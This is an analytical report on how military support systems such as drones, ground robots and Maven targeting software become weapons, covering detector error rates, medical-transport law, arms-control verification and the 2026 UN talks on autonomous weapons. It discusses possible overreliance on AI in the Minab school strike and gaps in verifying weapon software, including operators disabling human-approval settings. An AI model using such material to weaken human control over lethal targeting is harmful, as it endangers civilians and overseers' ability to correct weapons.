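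Headlines called this the first time that fully autonomous drones had killed people. That is hard to establish, because the 2021 UN report on Libya had already raised the possibility of an earlier case. According to dev.ua, there were also reports in 2023 of Ukrainian drones by themselves finding and attacking vehicles, which often have people in them.

Defence industry sources said that Ukraine prohibits AI from controlling the final stage of attacks on people, and Kokhanovskyy said the project had gone no further after the test because of existing restrictions. If so, a rule stopped machine selection of targets even though the maker considered the test successful. Officials at the same press event indicated that the government was discussing with companies whether to relax the rule, so it may not last.

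### From labelled video to the Maven Smart System

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The project had no weapon of its own. Its software would detect and label objects in footage from the campaign against the Islamic State group, and analysts would check the results.

Project Maven grew into the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that brings information from many sources together on one screen. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, made it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper, describes it as software "built for intelligence and targeting". It does not plan missions or direct thousands of drones, which CSIS thinks a future system should do.

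Navigation and surveillance software can become part of the kill chain without being a weapon, because each output is only information for the next person. Suppose a detector marks a possible missile launcher in a drone's video. The program adds coordinates and puts the launcher on a map. An analyst compares it with other intelligence and nominates it as a target. The program may then help the staff match it with an available weapon. An officer approves the strike and a crew fires. People make every decision that matters under Directive 3000.09, so nothing in this process counts as an autonomous weapon.

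But the software has influenced what those people considered. The analyst may never look at a launcher that the detector missed. An officer with little time and a list that covers a whole country may also find it easier to approve an item that comes with coordinates and a suggested weapon than to question it.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is more than one every 90 seconds. Each target could have received more than 90 seconds of human attention, because many teams can work at once and planners probably prepared many of the targets before the war. But checking every target carefully would have needed a great many people.

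One strike in the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, but said a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

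The suggested causes could all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. An old record might have described the site as military, the software might have passed the record on, and a hurried reviewer might have accepted it. A better detector would not help if it correctly found a building but the database was wrong about the building's use. If reviewers ignored a warning, better data might not have helped. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot say how much the software contributed.

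US policy has begun to focus more on such software. According to CSIS, the June 2026 presidential memorandum requires that people be able to monitor what AI systems do and take corrective action, and this requirement covers the systems themselves as well as the munitions they direct.

### What a 2 percent error rate means

A detector can be very useful to an analyst but far too unreliable to control a weapon. Suppose a drone films 20,000 objects, 100 of them military vehicles. The detector finds 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. The analyst then has 493 objects to check instead of 20,000, but 398 of those 493 are not military vehicles.

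The detector finds 95 of the 100 military vehicles. It also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 19,900 objects, which include cars, tractors and sheds, adding 398 false detections. Of the 493 objects it flags, 95, or about 19 percent, are military vehicles. The share is low because military vehicles are rare, so even a small error rate on the other objects produces many errors.

This is a good tool for an analyst. At ten seconds per object, checking all 20,000 would take about 56 hours, while checking the 493 flagged objects takes about 82 minutes and misses only five vehicles. The analyst throws out the 398 mistakes. A weapon that acts on the same flags has no analyst to do this, and if it attacked a flagged object at random, it would be wrong about four times out of five. A real weapon would probably do better by attacking the highest-scoring object, but that doesn't help if the network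 scores a tractor as highly as a gun carrier.

Extra checks can change the result a great deal, as these invented examples show:

| Change to the example | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 398 | 19% |
| Search only an area with 1,000 objects, 80 of them military | 76 | 18 | 81% |
| Raise the threshold, so the detector finds 70% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 70 | 20 | 78% |
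| Add a second detector with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes | 90 | 8 | 92% |
| Add a second detector that removes only half of the false flags | 90 | 199 | 31% |

The second row uses the same detector as the first and does better only because somebody sent it to a place with few civilian objects, so the choice of area is a large part of what the human still controls. The last two rows show why a second sensor may help less than expected. A thermal camera and an ordinary camera make some different mistakes, but both can misidentify a civilian truck with a warm engine as a target.

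Published error rates are often too vague for this calculation. CSIS reports that Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, has a false positive rate of 1.6 percent. This could mean that 1.6 percent of its alarms are false, or that 1.6 percent of harmless sounds set off an alarm, in which case most of its alarms could be false. Either rate would be tolerable for Zvook, because an alarm mainly leads someone to switch on a radar and look.

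### Why a surveillance test does not validate an attack

The people who test a surveillance tool mostly want to know how many vehicles it misses. They can set a low threshold for flagging something as a vehicle, since an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds. When the same software chooses targets for a weapon, a false alarm can kill people, so a setting that passed the surveillance test may be unacceptable.

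Conditions also differ between surveillance and strikes. The Avengers team's models for roadside cameras lost much of their value when the fighting moved. A diving drone films an object from changing angles, often through smoke or with a cheap camera, and the enemy sets out inflatable tanks as decoys. The team now keeps a validation dataset of images it did not use for training, including tanks under camouflage and anti-drone nets. This gives a fairer measure of false positives in video analysis, but it cannot measure what happens when the detector is connected to an engine and a warhead. The drone in Zaporizhzhia, for example, could have passed a test of recognising propane tanks and still have hit the wrong place.

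An attack can be wrong even when the software labels its target correctly. A detector may classify a person as infantry while that person is surrendering. When two Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian robot, they used a sign for which a detector trained only to find infantry would have had no category.

A more useful test would fly the complete weapon, under jamming, over a range with far more harmless objects than targets, and would count wrong attacks as carefully as hits. It would also include people surrendering, and targets that disappear behind a building while a similar vehicle drives out. Testers would have to repeat the test whenever the weapon moves to a different kind of area or gets new software. That could be often, because Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models as the Russians find new ways to hide.

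## Why does it matter if a support system is armed?

An armed robot can pass every technical test and still be a bad idea. Critics mostly object to the way support systems become weapons, while defenders point to the soldiers whom armed robots keep out of danger. Both sides have to guess what would have happened if the robots had stayed unarmed. The law on medical transport gives a more concrete reason to care. Wounded people can lose a legal protection if an army arms an evacuation robot or even just uses it to carry ammunition.

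### The slippery slope

In the critics' account, a parliament or a foreign donor agrees to a robot that carries water. Someone later uses its camera to direct artillery, then adds a gun, and treats the original agreement as covering both uses. Each change seems too small to oppose. By the time anyone objects, the army has paid for the fleet and trained the crews, so refusing seems wasteful.

This is a slippery-slope argument. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) uses the term for any case in which a decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will make a decision B, which you oppose. The argument therefore has to show that P(B | A) is noticeably higher than P(B | not A). Showing that A came before B is not enough.

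Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of armies that buy cargo robots later field armed robots, and that 55 percent of armies that never buy cargo robots also field armed ones. Most buyers of cargo robots would end up with armed robots, but the purchase would have raised the risk by only about five percentage points, assuming the two groups of armies are otherwise alike.

Volokh argues that a clear line between A and B matters only if the people who decide later will stop there. So it doesn't help much to reply that anyone can tell a crate from a machine gun, and critics need to identify a mechanism that makes later decision-makers less likely to stop at that line.

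The best-supported mechanism is cost. The laser turrets left over from Kosovo made it much easier to put a missile on the Predator. Rego (2026) observes in *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime* that flying an explosive drone takes much the same skills as flying a medical one, so an army that trains evacuation pilots has already done much of the training that attack pilots need. A trained crew and a working chassis make arming the system cheaper, so an army can take that step rationally. Critics tend to call this a sunk-cost problem, which isn't quite right, because the army is responding to lower future costs rather than to money already spent, which would be a poor reason to arm anything.

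Some evidence suggests that small steps escape attention. Volokh argues that voters and legislators have little time for minor changes, and that journalists rarely cover the sixth or seventh step in a sequence. France's unarmed Reapers were guiding other aircraft's bombs while ministers were still discussing whether to arm the Reapers themselves. But conspicuous steps do attract attention. German politicians, for example, argued for years about missiles for the Heron TP.

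Reasons can also carry over from one step to the next. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law article, treats slippery slopes in law and policy as involving justifications as well as actions. Saving soldiers' lives is a good reason to send ammunition forward on a robot. It is also a reason to put a gun on the robot, and perhaps later to let software fire the gun when the radio link fails. Anyone who accepts the supply robot for this reason needs some other principle to reject letting software fire the gun.

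None of these mechanisms makes arming inevitable. The US Air Force put its Firebees into storage years after one had hit a target with a missile, and Khartiia has been turning machine-gun robots back into supply carriers. Nobody has the data to say how much a support purchase raises the chance of an armed system. Taking the argument too seriously also does harm, because people may block a useful step for fear of what it could lead to, which Volokh calls "slippery slope inefficiency". An army that refused evacuation robots because someone might arm them would leave more of its wounded in the trenches.

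The complaint about consent is different because it doesn't depend on a slippery slope. If a donor paid for ambulances and a brigade turned them into gun carriages, the brigade went beyond what the donor agreed to, even if the guns were useful and would have arrived anyway. This is probably the critics' best point, but it leaves open whose consent should count. A brigade under attack may reasonably feel that its own soldiers have a stronger claim than a ministry in another country.

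### The case for arming

Defenders of arming support robots argue first that it saves soldiers' lives. An armed robot can replace infantry at an exposed position, as one did at the Ukrainian crossroads. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s war logistics go robotic in battle zones* reports that the Azov Brigade loses more than ten robots a month, which its operators equate to dozens of saved lives.

That is the operators' own estimate, though. It concerns transport robots, so it is better evidence for using robots than for arming them. Where robots are scarce, those who defend arming them would also have to show that the gun saves more lives than the cargo it displaces, and Ukraine's mission figures aren't enough to show that.

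They also argue that a remotely fired gun leaves the decision to shoot with a person. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, explains why that might matter. Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. Ramos authorised the shooting, but it hit the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but still wants people to make the lethal decision in close combat, because software compares patterns and cannot judge intent.

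A remote gun meets that standard. But the story also shows that a human decision guarantees little when the information behind it is wrong, and a remote gunner depends entirely on camera feeds and other people's reports. The human decision isn't certain to last, either. A robot in a gunfight can't wait for a lost radio link to return, so arming it gives the army a new reason to automate the firing, even if a human controls the gun today.

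The defenders answer the slippery slope argument directly by saying that wartime demand for weapons would have produced armed robots anyway. This is fairly convincing in Ukraine's case, since FPV drones never had a support stage. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race*, the country set out in early 2024 to make a million drones that year and later doubled the target.

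The argument that the weapons would have come anyway is less convincing for the French Reapers, because the delays crews faced while flying them unarmed helped create the demand for bombs. The argument also leaves out when the weapons would have come, how many there would have been, and who would have had to approve them.

### How the law protects medical transport

The legal consequences of arming a support system don't depend on any of these guesses. The rules are mainly in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I of 1977. The protocol defines a medical transport as any means of transportation, military or civilian, that is "assigned exclusively to medical transportation" and under the control of a competent authority of one of the warring parties (quoted in Jourdan, 2026, *When loss of protection does not permit attack*). The definition doesn't require a driver, so a robot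 can qualify.

Gillard (2026), in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, explains that a vehicle's assignment to medical transport can be permanent or temporary. While it lasts, the vehicle may carry only the wounded and sick, medical staff, equipment and supplies. The enemy may stop and search the vehicle but must not attack or unduly obstruct it.

A medical transport can lose this special protection if someone uses it for "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian work. Gillard's examples include moving ammunition, carrying able-bodied fighters and collecting military information. The enemy must first warn the users, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the protection ends only if they ignore the warning.

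Jourdan argues that even this is not enough to permit an attack. The vehicle must also be a military objective, meaning it contributes effectively to military action and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage. If it isn't one, the enemy may seize it but not bomb it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose commentaries on the conventions are influential, finds it hard to imagine a harmful act that would not also make a medical facility a military objective. Jourdan's counterexample is a hospital that hands out recruitment leaflets. The disagreement makes little difference for a vehicle full of shells, which would normally be a military objective.

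### Ammunition forward, wounded back

If a robot's standing job is both to carry ammunition to a trench and to bring wounded soldiers back, it was never *exclusively* assigned to medical work. Legally, it is much like any other army supply vehicle. It has no special protection to lose, so the enemy owes it no medical warning.

The wounded soldier keeps their own protection, so a drone pilot who sees a stretcher may not aim at the person on it. It is harder to say whether the pilot may destroy the robot underneath. Attackers must weigh the harm they expect to cause to civilians against the military gain, but lawyers disagree about how far attackers must also weigh harm to wounded soldiers. Kolb and Nakashima (2020), in *The notion of “acts harmful to the enemy” under international humanitarian law*, cite one proposal for a limited duty to do so where operationally feasible.

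Because an assignment can be temporary, a commander could in principle assign the robot to medical work for the return trip alone. It could carry no military cargo on that trip, and a competent authority would have to control its use. But an enemy pilot would see the same robot on the same road either way. Kolb and Nakashima discuss an ambulance that gathers intelligence near a checkpoint, leaves when warned and does it again the next week. They think it unreasonable to make the enemy start afresh each time. The robot's return trips would be lawful, unlike the ambulance's spying, but the enemy would similarly struggle to know when to trust it.

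A robot can also cause trouble without carrying ammunition. Rego points out that even a medical drone with a peaceful purpose collects reconnaissance as it flies. Using the video to steer around a crater is part of the medical job, but passing on the position of an enemy mortar that appears in the same video is probably a harmful act.

A gun makes the robot's status even more doubtful. Medical staff may carry weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Mull (2016), in *Critique of ICRC’s 2016 Commentary to Geneva Convention I*, reports the ICRC's view that this covers only "light individual weapons" and that a medical unit with crew-served weapons, such as heavy machine guns, loses its special protection. Mull, a former US Marine Corps lawyer, disagrees. He argues that the First Geneva Convention sets no limit on the type of weapon, that a field hospital might need a .50-calibre machine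 gun to stop a truck bomb, and that owning such a gun does no present harm to the enemy.

Many Ukrainian robots carry the Browning M2, a .50-calibre gun. Under the ICRC's view, an evacuation robot would lose its protection if it carried one. Under Mull's view, it might keep its protection if it did only medical work and its operator fired only at threats such as drones diving at the patient. That stretches an argument about medics defending themselves, since the operator may be kilometres away. Mull also concedes that heavy weapons may be bad policy because they confuse people about who is protected. If the robot approached a checkpoint while firing, the soldiers there could shoot back without warning.

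| Use of the robot | Is it a medical transport? | May the enemy attack it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only wounded people, medics and medical supplies | Yes, if a competent authority controls it | No |
| The same, but its operator reports enemy positions | Yes, but it can lose its special protection | Only after an ignored warning, and only if it is a military objective |
| Ammunition forward and wounded back, as one job | No | Generally yes, but not in order to hit the wounded |
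| Ammunition forward, then a separate medical assignment | On the return trip only | Not on the return trip |
| Only medical work, with a heavy machine gun | Disputed | ICRC view: it can lose special protection; Mull: not for the gun alone |

### Does the protection work in practice?

Many Ukrainian soldiers would say that this protection doesn't work in practice. In Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, the medical company commander Maksym Shtrul says that Russian forces try to hit anything that moves. About 15 FPV drones, as well as artillery, attacked one robot during an evacuation mission. Another early operation took around four robots to bring back one soldier. If the enemy is going to shoot regardless, carrying ammunition on the outbound trip adds little immediate risk for the wounded soldier.

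Whether a support system is armed could matter later in court. Jourdan notes that intentionally attacking medical transports that properly display the red cross or another protective emblem is a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. A prosecutor would have a much weaker case over an attack on a robot that had no emblem and regularly delivered shells.

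Rego proposes setting aside marked drones for medical work, with operators who do no attacking or scouting. That would be expensive for units that are already short of robots and use the same ones to carry ammunition, food and blood. Rego cites a price of about $34,000 for one ground robot used for evacuation, and a reserved robot would stand idle whenever nobody needed evacuating. Rego accepts that armies may prefer the efficiency of mixed use, but thinks they should then give up the special protection. A brigade that expects no restraint from the enemy will probably choose mixed use. If most brigades do, the enemy will have even less reason to hold its fire on a robot carrying a stretcher.

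### Civilians and aid deliveries

Mixed use can endanger civilians who never agreed to it. The legal category of "wounded and sick" includes expectant mothers, newborns and infirm people, so a robot assigned only to fetch them can be a medical transport. A healthy family leaving a village falls outside that category, though its members are still protected as civilians and an attacker must take the expected harm to them into account. But if the army also uses the robot to carry ammunition, the family may be riding on something the enemy is otherwise entitled to destroy.

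Aid deliveries depend even more on trust. Under ICRC's *Rule 55. Access for Humanitarian Relief to Civilians in Need*, warring parties must let impartial relief through quickly, subject to their right of control. Gillard explains that control can include searches and fixed routes. Soldiers can search a truck at a checkpoint and question its driver. They can't easily do that with a robot crossing open ground towards them, and it might be carrying explosives instead of food. A soldier who destroys an aid robot may therefore be making an honest mistake, and each attack with a converted carrier makes such mistakes more likely.

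Suspicion can stop medical work even when nobody fires. Gillard quotes a doctor in Ethiopia who told Human Rights Watch that ambulance drivers were unwilling to fetch patients because each side might accuse them of transporting the other's fighters. These were ordinary ambulances in a different war, so they are only an analogy for robots. A robot has no driver, but its operator, its owner and the people waiting for it could all face the same accusation.

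An aid group could paint its robots a different colour, publish their routes and keep its operators away from the army, but the enemy would still have to believe that somebody was checking what the robots carried. Gillard recommends that authorities use the supervision arrangements in the treaties, but could find no examples of how they had done so for medical transports during a war.

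## Can treaty definitions separate support systems from weapons?

A treaty can separate support systems from weapons only if governments agree on a definition and can check whether others comply with it. Cold War negotiators had to do both, because they often dealt with aircraft and missiles whose role was hard to judge from the outside. One of their definitions later nearly prevented the United States from arming the Predator drone with missiles.

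### The Predator and the INF Treaty

In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987) defines a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that sustains flight through the use ..." for most of its path. The ban applied to a ground-launched cruise missile only if it was also a "weapon-delivery vehicle". If a country had "flight-tested or deployed" one missile to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle.

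A Predator carries no pilot, flies on wings and takes off from the ground. The treaty measured a cruise missile's range by how far it could fly before running out of fuel. At 80 knots for 24 hours, a Predator would cover about 3,550 km, well within the range the treaty banned. The unarmed aircraft therefore fell outside the treaty only because it did not deliver weapons. On a literal reading, launching one Hellfire from a Predator in flight would have made every Predator a banned missile, including those that carried only cameras.

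Congress had made a simpler distinction at about the time of the treaty, when it told the Pentagon to put the services' separate drone programmes under a joint office and limited that office to "nonlethal" drones. Congress mainly wanted to stop the services from duplicating each other's work, so the restriction may owe little to the treaty. But the same office later ran the Predator's first trials without authority to arm the aircraft.

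In 2000, Ramon Lopez reported in Flight International that the Air Force had suspended its planned flight tests of the armed Predator while lawyers studied the treaty. Major General Kostelnik, whose armament centre was involved in the tests, expected to miss the start date of 17 November. Lopez noted that the lawyers' answer could also affect future combat drones. Meanwhile, the engineers worked on a Predator without its wings. This was a sensible precaution because the treaty counted even the airframe of a banned cruise missile as a complete missile.

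The government cleared the tests that December. In the US reading, a missile makes a one-way trip, while a drone that lands and flies again is an aircraft, whatever it carries. The treaty's range rule gives this some support, because it measures the flight from launch to "the point of impact", and a Predator that works properly has no point of impact. But that rule is only for measuring a cruise missile's range, and the treaty's definition of a cruise missile contains nothing about one-way flight.

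Russia never accepted the American reading. Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014) quotes the Russian foreign ministry as saying that American armed drones "evidently are covered by the definition". Thomas Moore, a former Senate staff member who wrote the post, replied that Moscow had not named a drone or shown that one had been flight-tested or deployed to deliver weapons. This reply is weak, since Predators had been firing missiles in several countries for more than a decade. Moore had a better point about Russia's motives. The ministry complained after the United States had publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and its complaint about drones did not answer that accusation.

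The US reading is probably the better one for the Predator, because few people would call an aircraft with landing gear a missile. But Russia's objection wasn't absurd, and in 2000 the Americans had been unsure enough to stop their own tests. Nobody with authority over both governments ever ruled on the dispute. Both suspended participation in the treaty in February 2019, and it lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

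### One-way attack drones

Many of today's long-range attack drones would be classified the same way under both readings. Russia's Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136, flies on wings from a ground launcher and destroys itself on its target. Its range is usually put at well over 1,000 km. If the treaty were still in force, the Geran-2 would be a banned cruise missile under both the Russian and American readings, regardless of its propeller and low price.

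The range limits would exclude many other weapons. An FPV drone flies far less than 500 km, so the treaty would not cover it. A Global Hawk can fly much farther than 5,500 km, so it would be outside the ban even if it carried bombs.

Converted aircraft are harder to classify under the American reading. In April 2024 Ukraine reportedly packed a light sport aircraft with explosives and flew it without a pilot to a drone factory more than 1,000 km away. The aircraft was designed to land, so judging by design would make it a reusable aircraft, but judging by the mission would make it a missile. A long-range cargo drone would raise the same problem, because its owner could decide just before a flight whether it would return.

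### What other treaties looked for

SALT II, the 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear forces, distinguished between versions of the same aircraft by "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that show whether an aircraft can do a particular job. For example, a version without bomb-bay doors cannot drop bombs from a bomb bay. The United States and the Soviet Union could check for such features by satellite, without visiting airfields.

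SALT II also treated an air-launched unarmed drone as different from a cruise missile only if outsiders could see the difference in its design. It barred both countries from converting unarmed drones into cruise missiles with ranges above 600 km, which was close to a ban on turning a support system into a weapon. The treaty never entered into force, so nobody learned how well the rule would have worked.

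New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, relied more on inspection. A country could remove a bomber from the nuclear count by converting it so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. On the B-1, American technicians welded sleeves into the fittings for cruise-missile pylons and took out cable connectors that nuclear weapons needed. Russian inspectors could then examine the converted bomber. Moore mentions that in 2013 they also checked at least one American missile silo that had been converted to launch targets for missile-defence tests.

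Even these conversions caused disputes. Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had made some B-52 bombers and submarine launch tubes permanently unable to carry nuclear weapons. These were large objects that took a long time to modify, and inspectors knew where they were. A change to a robot's payload would be harder to verify, because a Ukrainian unit can make one in two hours under a tree.

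The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 instead defines chemical weapons by purpose. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore lawful when used to treat a city's water but not when put in a bomb. Inspectors cannot observe intent, but they can visit declared plants, take samples and compare stocks with the amount the stated purpose would require.

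A purpose test could also cover a cargo robot without banning it, but the number of robots would be much weaker evidence of purpose. An army could plausibly use 22,000 robots for supply, and that is also enough for a very large armed force. It would be more useful to count weapon stations, firing controls and trained gunners, but the army might already have all of these for its other vehicles.

| Treaty | How it identified a weapon | What others could check | Problem with a robot that soldiers can rearm |
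|---|---|---|---|
| INF | One weapon test or deployment counts for the whole type | Tests, deployments and, until 2001, missile sites | Counts unarmed robots of the same type |
| SALT II | Visible features linked to a mission | Satellite images | The gun comes off, and software has no visible feature |
| New START | Whether a conversion had removed the nuclear role | The converted bomber, tube or silo | The next conversion may take only hours |
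| Chemical Weapons Convention | Purpose, judged partly by type and quantity | Declared plants, stocks and samples | The same number of robots suits either purpose |

### What an inspector can learn about software

An early argument about software arose in the last years of the INF Treaty. The United States was putting Mk-41 launchers on land in Romania and Poland to fire missile-defence interceptors. Ships also use the same kind of launcher to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, so Russia said the land version broke the treaty. Moore answered that the land launchers would hold only interceptors, but acknowledged that "certain software changes" can modify the sea-based launcher. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty lapsed, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 on land.

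The Pentagon said the test launcher was not the same as the system in Romania, and one test does not prove Russia's accusation. But nobody could have settled the matter by looking at the launcher from outside, because the answer depended on the missile canisters, wiring and control software inside.

Payload is much easier to verify than software. An inspector can open a robot's cargo bay, look for a gun mount, trace the cables and ask for a demonstration. The result holds only until soldiers attach something else. The inspection also has to be close, because a detonator may be the only sign that a mine carrier is meant to explode.

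For an armed robot, the inspector also needs to know whether the software can choose a target and fire. In one method, both governments would test a version of the program and compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The inspector would later compute the hash of the software on a robot in service. If the two hashes matched, the robot would be running the tested program.

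This method has several gaps. The tested program may have a setting that makes it wait for a gunner's approval, and an operator may be able to switch that setting off without changing the program. The inspector would also need to check the settings and any neural network the program loads. The robot might report a false hash, so the inspector would want to read its memory with trusted equipment. A unit could also install a different version by radio after the inspector left.

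Governments would also have to show each other their code, which they are very reluctant to do. In September 2026 Türkiye's delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons said that nothing in the agreed text should require states to share source code or training data, according to an automatic UN transcript. This reluctance is understandable, because an enemy could use the code to learn how a weapon recognises tanks and disguise its own accordingly.

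Investigators can sometimes learn more from a wreck, as they did from the unencrypted data in the Zaporizhzhia drone. This helps establish what happened, but only after people have died, and encryption would make the data much harder to read.

### The definition in the UN talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. Its members add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed by consensus on a working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which is not yet part of any treaty.

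*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the definition. It describes the system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly effect and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

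The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that an earlier version, from November 2024, covered systems that could "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it. The new version requires a system to be able to identify, select and engage a target, so it is narrower in this respect. A weapon that selects from a list of targets that people have already identified might have met the old wording but not the new one.

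Shortly before the text's adoption, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the talks, explained that its test is what a system can do, not its main function or the purpose it was designed for. Some delegations had proposed tests based on function or purpose, but the group did not adopt them. This matters for mission creep because, under a test of original purpose, a government could keep calling a robot a supply vehicle after giving it a gun and software to fire it.

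The text excludes attacks in which people have chosen the specific target, or specific group of targets, and the timing. The chair described such a group much as US policy does, as a particular formation that people have selected. A system given only a class of targets is still covered by the characterisation.

An unarmed vehicle seems to fall outside the definition, however well it drives itself, because the combination has to include a weapon. Decision-support software is mostly outside it too. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that an earlier draft would not cover AI programs that help people choose targets. The final wording probably excludes a program like Maven too, since an officer approves the strike and a crew carries it out.

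Sari thinks the boundary is less secure than this. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that merely helped a weapon. A military weather station, for example, may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together", could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds the target, another program confirms it and whichever weapon is nearest fires. The chair said the new phrase means the same as the old one.

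Sari also worries that a sensor could be covered by the text merely because it is *capable* of contributing to an attack, which might make it subject to a weapons review. That seems to stretch the wording, since the combination must be capable of attacking, not each part. But as Sari points out, the parts may be combined for only a few minutes. If a surveillance drone could send video to an autonomous weapon but nobody has connected them yet, it is unclear whether the combination exists.

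### What states wanted, and what they decided

Governments interpreted even the agreed text differently. Türkiye said the requirement for human control should still allow a weapon to act on its own within limits a person had approved beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection. Autonomous navigation is fairly harmless in a supply robot, but self-protection is a larger exception, because a robot that shoots at whatever threatens it is using force, and its owner may still describe it as a carrier that defends its cargo.

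The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the draft characterisation but proposed two further rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The paper gave the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers, which an autonomous weapon might hit after the bus had returned to civilian use. A supply robot that an aid group has borrowed from an army could face the same danger.

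States disagreed most about whether the text should lead to binding law. In September more than 70 states supported using the text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Russia told a preparatory meeting that existing law applied and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Austria replied that "another deliberative mandate" would not resolve the open questions. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

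The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the proposals and the final UN document (CCW/CONF.VII/11). The United States wanted a non-binding text because states could update it more easily as technology changed, with a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states wanted negotiators to prepare a binding protocol within a year.

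The conference endorsed the experts' elements, including the characterisation. It told the experts to write an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", and to report in 2028, including a recommendation on whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. Their previous mandate required them only to agree on elements of an instrument, so this is some progress, but the conference did not decide to negotiate a treaty.

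The final document does not name the states that objected. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, states would still "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions under the draft as it stood at around two in the morning on 21 November. Russia reportedly objected to that verb and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the verb was "elaborate" and the mention was gone. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to Russian and American opposition.

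The consensus rule gave those two governments more influence than they have in the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority. Three weeks earlier, the Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. Russia and the United States voted against. A treaty outside the CCW could therefore attract many states, but probably not Russia or the United States, and Russia already uses the kind of weapon the treaty would regulate.

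### A cargo robot under the CCW text

The agreed wording can be tested on a supply robot like the Rubizh brigade's, which soldiers can convert for assault and back again. The answers below are based on that wording and the chair's explanation, since no court or UN body has applied the text to such a robot. They assume that any weapon could kill someone.

| State of the robot | What an inspector would see | Is it a lethal autonomous weapon system? |
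|---|---|---|
| Carries water, and a soldier drives it | A cargo bay | No |
| Carries water and drives itself | A cargo bay and sensors | No |
| Has a machine gun that only a gunner can fire | A gun | No |
| Has the same gun, and software that could choose targets and fire but is switched off | The same gun | Probably yes |
| Has the same gun and software, switched on | The same gun | Yes |
| Carries water again, with the gun in a shed | A cargo bay | No |

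Mounting a gun is the most visible change soldiers make to a support robot, but the CCW text treats the robot the same before and after. This is reasonable in a text about autonomy, but it means the CCW talks are not designed to stop armies from arming support robots. Even a protocol based on this text would not restrict most of the armed robots in Ukraine, because a person still decides when they fire.

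The change that matters under the text is invisible from outside. Row four also depends on what "capable" means. A robot is surely capable of attacking by itself if an operator only has to flip a switch. This is less clear if the robot needs an update that the manufacturer has finished but not yet sent. If the army would still have to write the program, the robot is probably not capable yet, though nearly any armed robot with a camera and a good computer could become so. The chair's explanation does not settle how much work can remain before a robot no longer counts as capable.

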